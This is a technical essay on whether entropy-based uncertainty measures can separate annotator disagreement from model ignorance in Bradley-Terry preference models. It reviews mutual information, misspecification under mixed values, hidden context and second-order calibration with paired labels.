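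Wimmer and colleagues use this dependence to question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when annotators disagree. They conclude that the difference could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, which it would approach as data accumulate. The argument relies on the disputed requirement that ignorance is greatest under the uniform belief, so a defender of the additive decomposition can reject that requirement.

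Their experiments are evidence that the dependence matters in practice. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and networks with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training data grew. The ambiguity of the images doesn't depend on how many of them a network has seen, so part of what the estimate measured at the start was ignorance.

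In another test, Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images by varying amounts, for example to three by three pixels. The ensembles' aleatoric estimates rose, but mutual information stayed low even as accuracy fell sharply, though they had expected it to rise somewhat. This result is weaker evidence against mutual information, since a network trained on many tiny images may have correctly learned that they are ambiguous.

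*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes the same problem in language models and calls it "epistemic leakage". An estimate of a question's ambiguity based on the variety of a model's answers also reflects what the model doesn't know. The paper proposes listing the question's plausible interpretations instead. Because of this leakage, a developer who uses a preference model's expected entropy to find contested questions will also find questions on which the model merely lacks data.

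### The margin effect

Write m for the mean of a Bradley-Terry model's belief about the reward margin and s for its standard deviation. For small s, the earlier approximation becomes

mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s² nats, with p = σ(m)

At a mean margin of 0, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but it falls to 0.0177 at a mean margin of 4, where the predicted share is 98.2%. The same uncertainty about the reward therefore counts about one-fourteenth as much at a margin of 4 as at 0.

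The approximation works well for a simple ensemble with s = 1. If half the members have a margin of −1 and half have a margin of 1, mutual information is 0.160 bits. If the margins are 3 and 5, it is 0.013 bits, although the two halves still differ by two units of reward.

This is because a label on a lopsided pair gives little information about the margin. Almost everyone will choose A whether the margin is 3 or 5, so a vote for A hardly helps to tell the two apart. The quantity p(1 − p) is the Fisher information of one label about the margin, which measures how much the label narrows down the margin. If s is 1, it takes about four labels at a margin of 0 to match the information already in the model's belief, and about 57 at a margin of 4.

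This makes a single threshold hard to interpret. The threshold of 0.014 bits, equivalent to about 50 direct votes on a pair, corresponds to a standard deviation in the margin of 0.28 when the mean margin is 0 and roughly 1 when it is 4.

Whether the effect is a defect depends on how the developer uses the preference model. Members with margins of 3 and 5 predict that 95.3% and 99.3% of people will choose A, so the difference between them hardly matters for predicting votes. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the scores themselves, and a two-point error in the score changes the training reward by two points wherever it occurs. Optimisation also favours responses that score far above ordinary ones, and comparisons between the two have large margins, where mutual information is least sensitive to errors in the reward.

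### The limit for remote options

The approximation fails when the spread is large, as it may be for options far from anything people have compared. Suppose that the model computes scores with a linear output layer and has a Gaussian belief about the layer's weights, with mean w̄ and covariance Σ. If d is the difference between the two options' features, then

m = w̄ᵀd and s = √(dᵀΣd)

Making d ten times longer makes both m and s ten times larger, and their ratio stays the same.

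As m and s grow together, the logistic function pushes nearly every candidate prediction close to 0 or 1. Expected entropy then goes to zero. The averaged prediction tends to the chance that the margin is positive, which is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Mutual information takes up all the remaining entropy:

mutual information → H(Φ(m/s))

For m/s = 1, the chance of a positive margin is 0.84, and the limit is about 0.63 bits.

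| Mean and standard deviation of the margin | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = s = 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| m = s = 10 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Limit as both grow | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

Only margins within a few units of zero contribute much entropy, and the share of the belief in that band shrinks in proportion to 1/s. When m = s = 10, the model gives an 86% chance that more than 95% of the pool prefers the same option. In effect, it predicts that people would be nearly unanimous about an option nobody has considered, but leaves uncertain which way they would go. No labels support this prediction. It comes from combining linear scores with the logistic function, which turns a wide belief about the margin into a belief that most pools are close to unanimous.

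Reading expected entropy as disagreement therefore gives the wrong answer for a remote option that would divide people. Mutual information does better when m/s is small, since it rises towards a high limit and could trigger a flag. But that limit depends on m/s, not on the distance from the training data. It drops to 0.16 bits at m/s = 2 and to 0.015 bits at m/s = 3, which is about the same as for a pair on which 50 people have voted. If the linear layer extrapolates with a ratio of 3, moving even further from the training data won't produce a flag. Real networks may not extrapolate linearly, so this problem won't necessarily arise in every preference model.

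### Whether other measures escape

The most common alternative splits variance instead of entropy and uses the variance of p as the epistemic part. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt it in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, arguing that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues found. It passes the test of moving a belief along the scale but fails the test of the uniform belief, because that belief has a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.25 for the 0-or-1 belief.

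Variance also makes the margin effect worse. Grünefeld and colleagues approximate the variance of a prediction from its gradient, which is its sensitivity to small changes in the parameters. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, so the variance is about [p(1 − p)]² s². The same uncertainty about the reward therefore adds 200 times less variance at a margin of 4 than at 0. Grünefeld and colleagues also treat all the parameters as equally uncertain and independent, which lets them estimate uncertainty from one forward and backward pass through a single network, but this simplification doesn't remove the factor [p(1 − p)]².

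Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, offer a whole family of measures. A proper scoring rule is a loss that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting honest probabilities. They draw two candidate predictions at random from the model's belief, treat one as the truth, and define epistemic uncertainty as the average extra loss from predicting the other. The developer chooses the loss:

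- **Logarithmic loss** gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of candidates, which for small s is twice the mutual information.
- **Brier loss**, the squared error of the probabilities, gives four times the variance of p, so it has the same 200-fold effect.
- **Spherical loss**, which divides each probability by the length of the probability vector, has an effect of about 540-fold.
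- **Zero-one loss** counts only cases in which the candidates differ about which option the majority prefers. At a margin of 4 with a small spread, it is close to zero.

Hofman and colleagues intend this flexibility. Zero-one loss measures uncertainty about which option to choose, and a developer who only wants to make that choice may have no reason to care whether the majority is 95% or 99%.

The Jensen–Rényi divergence replaces the entropy in mutual information with Rényi entropy, a generalisation that can give more weight to likely outcomes. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble of Bradley-Terry reward models for simulated robots. If a developer applies the order-2 divergence to the predicted labels, using the Rényi entropy −ln(p² + (1 − p)²), the margin effect is more than ten-thousandfold. *UBP2* instead applies the divergence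 to predicted rewards, which the logistic function doesn't compress. The margin effect can then disappear, but each ensemble member's scores include an arbitrary constant that may distort the result.

The table compares the main candidate measures. For those based on entropy, it gives small-spread values in nats. The pairwise measures average over two independent draws from the belief.

| Measure | Value for small s | Value at margin 0 relative to margin 4 | Limit when m = s and both grow |
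|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | ½ p(1 − p) s² | 14 times | 0.63 bits |
| Pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence | p(1 − p) s² | 14 times | No upper limit |
| Pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence | ¼ p(1 − p) s² | 14 times | 0.27 bits |
| Variance of p | [p(1 − p)]² s² | 200 times | 0.13 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence of labels, order 2 | 4[p(1 − p)]³ s² / (1 − 2p(1 − p))² | About 10,600 times | 0.45 bits |
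| Variance of the margin | s² | Equal | No upper limit |

Of these measures, only the variance of the margin avoids the margin effect entirely. The pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence shows the same fourteenfold effect as mutual information, but it has no ceiling for remote options and grows by about 0.24 nats for each unit of s when m = s. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the lack of a ceiling makes it unstable, because one member that gives an outcome almost no chance can dominate the average. They suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant, as more stable but less sensitive. With any of these measures, expected entropy still goes to zero for remote options.

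### Evidence from questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measures track a model's actual error when the right answer is a distribution. They used language models answering factual questions, such as one asking for an essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct.

They obtained the true distributions by counting how often each answer appears together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used a second model to check that the passages stated the fact. The shares for heat, fuel and oxygen were 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with one right answer. Counts from other text collections gave similar distributions.

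They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and its prediction. They scored each estimator by how often it ranked two questions in the same order as this divergence did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They computed mutual information over an ensemble of three language models from different developers, with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters. They did this once with the base versions and once with versions trained to follow instructions. They also tested each model alone using semantic entropy, which is the entropy of its answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

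| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information did well when each question had one answer but ranked the MAQA questions no better than chance. On those questions, it had no advantage over semantic entropy, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Performance fell steadily as the true distribution became more spread out, and on the most ambiguous questions many of the estimators ranked errors in the wrong order.

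Tomov and colleagues explain the contrast with a bound. When only one answer is right, a prediction with high entropy must give that answer a low probability, so the error is large. Mutual information can't exceed total entropy, so high mutual information also guarantees a large error. Ambiguity removes this guarantee, because the averaged prediction can be right even when the ensemble members disagree. If half an ensemble predicts 0.95 and half predicts 0.05, mutual information is 0.71 bits, but the average of 0.5 is exactly right for an evenly split annotator pool.

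This example alone is weak evidence against mutual information, which equals the model's expected error if its belief is sound, because an ensemble can be right by luck on one question. The rankings are stronger evidence because they cover thousands of questions, so luck should average out.

Defenders of mutual information can still object to the experiment. Three language models from different developers are a crude approximation to a posterior, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data. The questions were also factual, and the models were not Bradley-Terry preference models. The results do show that mutual information can fail badly under ambiguity when the ensemble is rough, as it usually is in preference modelling.

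### Ranking queries and setting thresholds

The main reply to these objections is that Houlsby and colleagues proposed mutual information for choosing the next label, and for that purpose several of its supposed faults are advantages. It ranks the 0-or-1 belief above the uniform one because a single vote settles the 0-or-1 belief. It gives lopsided pairs a low value because another vote on them would reveal little about the margin.

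*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supports this reply with experiments. In the active-learning setups it examines, total entropy is a better estimate than mutual information of how much entropy unlimited data would remove. Choosing labels by mutual information still produced better models than choosing them by total entropy, which suggests that this long-run reduction isn't what matters when choosing labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information works because it estimates the information about the parameters that one more label would provide. In their simple models with exact Bayesian calculation, it tracked this short-run gain more closely than the long-run reduction. They don't claim that this holds in every setting.

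An uncertainty estimate that helps choose which labels to collect doesn't necessarily help a robot act cautiously. Nabail and colleagues rewarded their simulated robots for exploring uncertain behaviour during training, and average success across ten tasks rose from 62.6% to 76.1%. Dropping only the Jensen–Rényi bonus for reward uncertainty still left success at 75.5%, so most of the gain came from elsewhere. When they instead penalised uncertainty at test time, success fell on all four tasks they report, in one case from 77.7% to 30.8%. They speculate that their uncertainty estimates help with exploration but are not a reliable guide to risk. The penalty also covered uncertainty about the robot's movements and future rewards, so the failure can't be attributed to the reward ensemble alone.

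Bickford Smith and colleagues propose choosing the measure based on the decision and its loss function. Predicting a distribution under logarithmic loss leads to entropy, and predicting a number under squared error leads to variance. For a preference model, this suggests mutual information if the aim is to predict votes, and the variance of the margin if a second system will be trained on the scores.

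The variance of the margin also has a drawback, which is that it can differ widely between pairs with the same number of votes. With a uniform prior on p, it is 3.29 before any votes, 0.36 after five votes each way, and 1.74 after ten votes to none. A flag based on it would therefore mark the unanimous pair well before the divided one, whereas mutual information is nearly equal for the two. A developer has a reason to keep mutual information if the flag is meant to show that too few people have judged a pair, and a reason to replace it if the flag is meant to show that the score could be far off.

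## The case that mixed human values break the split

The objections to mutual information so far apply even if some reward function reproduces how the annotator pool divides on every pair. If people in the pool hold different values, there may be no such function. As labels accumulate, the posterior then narrows around the reward function that comes closest. Mutual information falls to zero even though the model's predictions are wrong, because it only measures how much the candidate reward functions differ from each other.

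Mixed values don't always break the split. Suppose half the annotators rank a set of options in one order and the other half rank them in reverse. The annotators then divide evenly on every pair, which a model can match exactly by giving all the options equal scores. The entropy split correctly gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty for each pair.

A Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit the votes when people split unevenly between opposing rankings. Suppose 80% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 20% rank them C, B, A, so each pair divides 80 to 20. Matching the votes on A against B and on B against C requires a score margin of 1.39 for each pair. Margins add up, so the margin between A and C would have to be 2.77, which predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C. Therefore, no set of scores gives 80% for all three pairs.

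### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the preference model. When developers pool labels anonymously, an annotator's identity is hidden context. The instructions an annotator followed and the annotator's momentary errors can be too.

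In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the grant.

Formally, each option has a utility u(A, z) that depends on the hidden context z. In a given context, a person chooses the option with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. The share of labels that favour A over B is then an average over contexts:

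P(A ≻ B) = Pr[u(A, z) > u(B, z)] + ½ Pr[u(A, z) = u(B, z)]

This is much more general than the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires differences between annotators to follow the same logistic distribution for every pair.

### Why the learned scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks options by their Borda count. In elections, the Borda count scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below that candidate. For a set of K options, the equivalent is the average share of people who prefer an option to the others, where an option ties with itself:

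BC(A) = (1/K) Σ_B P(A ≻ B)

The theorem assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of options. It also assumes that training can give each option any score, whereas a real network can produce only some combinations of scores. Training may include a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best set of scores exists.

The proof depends on what is true at the minimum of the loss. There, a small change to the score of A cannot reduce the loss. Without the penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives

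Σ_{B≠A} σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ_{B≠A} P(A ≻ B)

The left side is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities that A beats each other option, and the right side is the sum of the true shares. If we add ½ to both sides, for the comparison of A with itself, the right side becomes K times the Borda count and the left side becomes an increasing function of A's score. This function is the same for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The penalty adds a term that also increases with the score, so the conclusion still holds.

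The equation also shows why the entropy split can fail. Training matches each option's average win rate, but not necessarily the votes on any particular pair.

An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in another proof shows that a preference model can favor an option that loses to another on both majority preference and average utility. Option X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes X, and 1 for the rest. Option Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to Y, 60% prefer it to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so the model scores Y highest. Solving for the scores gives a prediction that 46% of people prefer X to Y, when 60% actually do.

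The Borda result also depends on drawing pairs uniformly. If developers collect more labels on some pairs than on others, each term in the two sums gets a weight, and the scores need not follow the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the Borda result as established and describes loss functions as implicit voting rules. In Bradley-Terry training, the choice of which pairs to label is also part of the voting rule.

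### How a model becomes certain of a false prediction

The clearest failure comes from a cycle. Three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every pair splits 2/3 to 1/3. Matching these votes would take a margin of 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, but the three margins must add up to zero because the comparisons start and end at A.

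All three options have a Borda count of 1/2, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 1/2 for every pair. With n labels, the posterior weight of a parameter setting is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. Settings with a higher loss than the best one therefore lose weight exponentially as n grows, even if the best one is wrong. With 1,000 labels on each pair, mutual information is about 0.0005 bits. In the limit, it is zero and the aleatoric estimate is 1 bit, so neither term shows that the model's predictions are wrong. The true entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 division is 0.918 bits.

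The vote counts are evidence against the model. An evenly divided pool would almost never produce 667 votes to 333, a result more than ten standard deviations from an even split. The posterior doesn't reveal this mismatch because it only compares reward functions with each other, and none of them can represent a cycle.

Larger cycles produce larger errors. If ten equal groups of annotators rank ten options in the same circular order, but each group starts one place further along than the last, then 90% of annotators prefer each option to the next one in the circle. The model still predicts an even split for each pair.

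Uneven sampling can make the model favour the wrong option. If developers compare A with B four times as often as each of the other pairs in the three-group cycle, the best fit ranks A first and predicts that 56% of people prefer A to C, when the true share is 33%.

The table shows the best Bradley-Terry fit for the three pools described above, with unlimited labels and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. Mutual information is zero in every row.

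| Pool and pair | True share | Predicted share | True entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 pool, A over B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 80–20 pool, A over C | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| X over Y | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| X over Z | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Y over Z | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Three-group cycle, every pair | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

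The model can overestimate or underestimate disagreement on a single pair. In the 80–20 pool, it predicts that 13% of people will disagree with the majority on A versus C, but 20% do.

On average, though, the estimate is too high, and by an exact amount. At the best fit, multiplying every score by a common factor cannot reduce the loss. If p is the true share and p̂ the predicted share, it follows that the average of (p − p̂) times the margin is zero. The average loss then equals the average entropy of the predictions, which gives

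average H(p̂) = average H(p) + average KL(p ‖ p̂)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the averages run over the comparisons in the training data. For the three-group cycle, this is 1 = 0.918 + 0.082. The whole cost of the misspecification therefore counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The same equation holds for any network that is free to rescale its scores without a penalty.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this happens with uncertainty estimates in general. They divide a model's ignorance into variance (how much its predictions would change with different data or a different training run) and bias (how far its average prediction is from the truth). Standard epistemic estimates capture only some of the variance, while bias inflates the aleatoric estimate. In one demonstration, they trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates sharply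 in a region with almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, and the ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues worry mainly about bias from limited data and from regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training. They expect large networks to be flexible enough to represent the truth. Bradley-Terry models are an exception. A larger network can represent more complicated scores, but for any three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C must still equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

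Unlimited data therefore can't guarantee a correct aleatoric estimate for a Bradley-Terry model. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves such a guarantee for regression models, but only if some parameter setting matches the truth. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly proves that mutual information captures only the part of a model's estimation error that comes from disagreement within the posterior.

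### Evidence from annotators who disagree

These examples show what could go wrong, but not how divided real annotators are. *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which they reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, a smaller share than in MultiPref.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A pair could have several causes. Disagreement about the right length was the most common, affecting 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation affected 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs involved two responses that refused the request in different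 ways. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge differently, affected 14% and 24%.

Most of this disagreement therefore seems to reflect what people want from a response, although much of it concerns length and format rather than moral questions. Some of it may be individual noise. MultiPref allows a partial check because each pair has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still disagreed substantially. This suggests that some of the disagreement is lasting, though two people can easily agree by chance.

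*Diverging Preferences* then tested whether reward models can identify divided pairs. The researchers used Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label, then tested both on held-out pairs. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

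| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The results for majority labels are unsurprising, because taking the majority removes the disagreement from the training data. Training on all the labels keeps the disagreement in the data. It made the models less confident overall, but on MultiPref they were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where annotators agreed.

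The researchers also measured how often a pair that divided annotators had a smaller margin than a pair they agreed on, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger reward models tested on MultiPref did no better. Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.49, and Nemotron, with 70 billion, scored 0.40. Models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, such as the distributional preference learning models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, scored above chance.

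For a single Bradley-Terry model, ranking pairs by margin is the same as ranking them by the entropy of the prediction, so this is a fairly direct test of whether that entropy reveals disagreement. The models failed it, but that doesn't prove misspecification was the cause. The datasets contain only 10,000 to 12,000 pairs, and the models may not have learned which new responses divide people. The mutual information of an ensemble might have revealed this ignorance, but a single model doesn't provide that measure.

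In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of votes for each response had smaller margins than those trained on majority labels, and they conclude that disagreement shrinks the margin in Bradley-Terry models. *Diverging Preferences* found a similar drop in confidence, but on MultiPref the drop was about as large for pairs annotators agreed on as for pairs that divided them. Smaller margins overall therefore don't show that a model has learned where people disagree.

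Using vote shares did improve the predicted probabilities in some tests. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref had a mean squared error of 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, lower than that of the model trained on majority labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different hidden context, the criterion that annotators applied. They trained preference models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is more harmless. They then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1%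 for the one trained on both.

The researchers had deliberately strengthened this effect. In the original dataset, the prompt usually reveals which criterion applies, and the model learned to use this cue, so they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. Context is hidden only to the extent that a model cannot infer it from its input, so violations in ordinary data may be milder.

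### What defenders of the split can reply

One reply is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that this is enough for optimisation, because any increasing transformation of the true reward is highest for the same response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even with hidden context, the scores rank options by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. This condition is hard to meet in a pool with mixed values, where some options are more divisive than others.

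Even when the order is right, this reply works for the reward model but not for the entropy split, which depends on the predicted probabilities. In the 80–20 pool, for example, the model ranks the three options as the majority does, but its estimate of disagreement is wrong for every pair.

Developers can also keep the split and abandon Bradley-Terry. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe a generative alternative that learns how often each combination of winner and loser appears in the data. The predicted share who prefer A to B is then

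P(A ≻ B) = P(A wins, B loses) / [P(A wins, B loses) + P(B wins, A loses)]

In the three-group cycle, A beats B in 2/9 of all comparisons and B beats A in 1/9, so A wins the correct 2/3 of the comparisons between them. The margins do not have to add up. If the model is flexible enough to include the true distribution, then with unlimited data its mutual information will fall to zero and its expected entropy will converge to 0.918 bits, as the defence of the split requires.

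This flexibility takes more data. A set of 100 options has 99 free scores under Bradley-Terry but 4,950 separate pairwise probabilities, although a network can share information between similar pairs. The model also has no single score to use as a reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes one way to train without such a score, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players.

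Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry formula holds if, for a given prompt, the process that produces winning responses is independent of the one that produces losing responses. Developers can arrange this by generating good and bad responses separately. If they instead create each winner by editing the loser, the formula may fail even when all annotators have the same values.

A third reply is that small violations may matter little in practice. *Whose Gold?* provides some support, because the crowdworkers and experts ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically despite disagreeing on individual pairs. But this stability is largely due to the small number of models. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Moreover, a flag applies to individual comparisons, where errors don't average out as they do in a ranking.

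In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on data that fitted the Bradley-Terry formula and on altered data that did not, but for which the closest Bradley-Terry model was the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted shares fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the data that fitted. With the altered data, it fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, even though the learned scores were still approaching those of the closest Bradley-Terry model.

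An average error of 0.066 will often be harmless when choosing the better of two responses. But it corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.013 bits per comparison, about the mutual information of a pair on which 50 people have voted. More data would remove part of that error, but not the part due to misspecification. Mutual information would keep falling as labels accumulated, so a flag based on it would eventually stop marking these predictions as uncertain.

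## The case that one anonymous label per comparison cannot separate the two

A more flexible model can represent mixed values, but it still has to learn from the labels how people divide on each comparison. The remaining objection to the entropy split is that one anonymous label per comparison can't show how they divide, whatever model or uncertainty measure the developer uses.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about X-rays. A model predicts from a scan whether a bone needs a cast, and for a large group of scans it predicts 50%. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that any doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. Alternatively, half the scans may clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. If each scan is labeled with one doctor's opinion,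 half the labels are yes in both cases.

A second, independent opinion on each scan reveals the difference, because two doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

The same holds for pairs of chatbot responses. A pair that divides the annotator pool evenly is like an ambiguous scan, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Pairs on which the pool is unanimous but the model can't predict which response it prefers are like the clear scans, and the uncertainty is epistemic. With one label per pair, the data look the same in both cases, so an ensemble's mutual information can't distinguish them either. With two labels per pair from different people, a single disagreement rules out unanimity. If the pool is evenly divided on every pair, the chance that two people agree on all ten of ten pairs is 1 in 1,024.

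Most groups of pairs lie between these extremes. Let p be the share of the pool that prefers A on a pair drawn at random from a group the model treats alike, and let p̄ be the average of p over the group. A single label favours A with probability p̄, however much p varies. For two people's labels on the same pair,

P(both choose A) = E[p²] = p̄² + Var(p)

Var(p) is the epistemic part of the variance split. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate it for the group, although they give little information about any one pair.

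The two labels must be independent draws from the pool, which rules out some common ways of cleaning data. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best out of up to five. If annotators could only answer A or B, any five labels would include three that agree, so this rule would make every pair look unanimous. The six-point scale they used weakens this effect, but selecting labels for agreement still makes annotator disagreement look like model ignorance.

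### Second-order calibration

In both X-ray cases, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because half the labels are yes where it predicts 50%. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, define a stricter standard called second-order calibration. The model must also report a variance that equals the actual variance of the vote shares among the pairs it treats alike.

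Nobody observes the vote shares directly, so Johnson and colleagues train the model to predict two people's answers to the same question. The model is allowed to "cheat" by using one answer to predict the other. If the model already has the right vote share, the first answer doesn't improve the prediction. When 70% of the pool prefers A, a second randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of preferring A whatever the first person said. If the model hasn't learned whether the pool leans towards A or B, the first answer is evidence of which way it leans, and a well-trained model will use it.

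The size of the change gives the variance:

V = P̂(A) × [P̂(A | another person chose A) − P̂(A)]

where P̂ is the model's predicted probability. This follows from the formula for two labels, since P̂(A) times the conditional probability is the predicted chance that both people choose A. Suppose the model starts at 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 after seeing a vote for A, V is 0, and the model is treating the pool as evenly divided. If it moves to 1, V is 0.25, the largest possible value, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. A move to 0.68 gives a V of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 in the vote share.

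Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its predictions for pairs of answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense. They also show that, among cases with the same V, at least 95% have a true share within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. If V is 0.002, this bound is 0.2.

A developer can also use paired labels to check an existing Bradley-Terry model without retraining it. Let y₁ and y₂ be two people's labels on a pair, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B, and let p̂ be the model's prediction. Because the labels are independent once the pair is fixed,

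E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)²

so the average of this product over many pairs estimates the model's mean squared error in predicting vote shares. With one label, the closest equivalent is E[(y − p̂)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)², which adds the pool's own variability to the error. Johnson and colleagues use the product to correct a poorly calibrated variance estimate, and their correction requires no assumptions about how people vote.

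The check detects the kind of misspecification that mutual information does not detect. In the three-group cycle, where the model predicts 1/2 instead of 2/3, the product averages (1/6)², or 0.028, no matter how many labels the model has trained on.

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each category. They also made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the centre of each image. The table compares each method's average epistemic variance with its actual squared error, both summed over categories. SNGP is a type of network designed to account for how far an input is from the training data.

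| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP with its own variance estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
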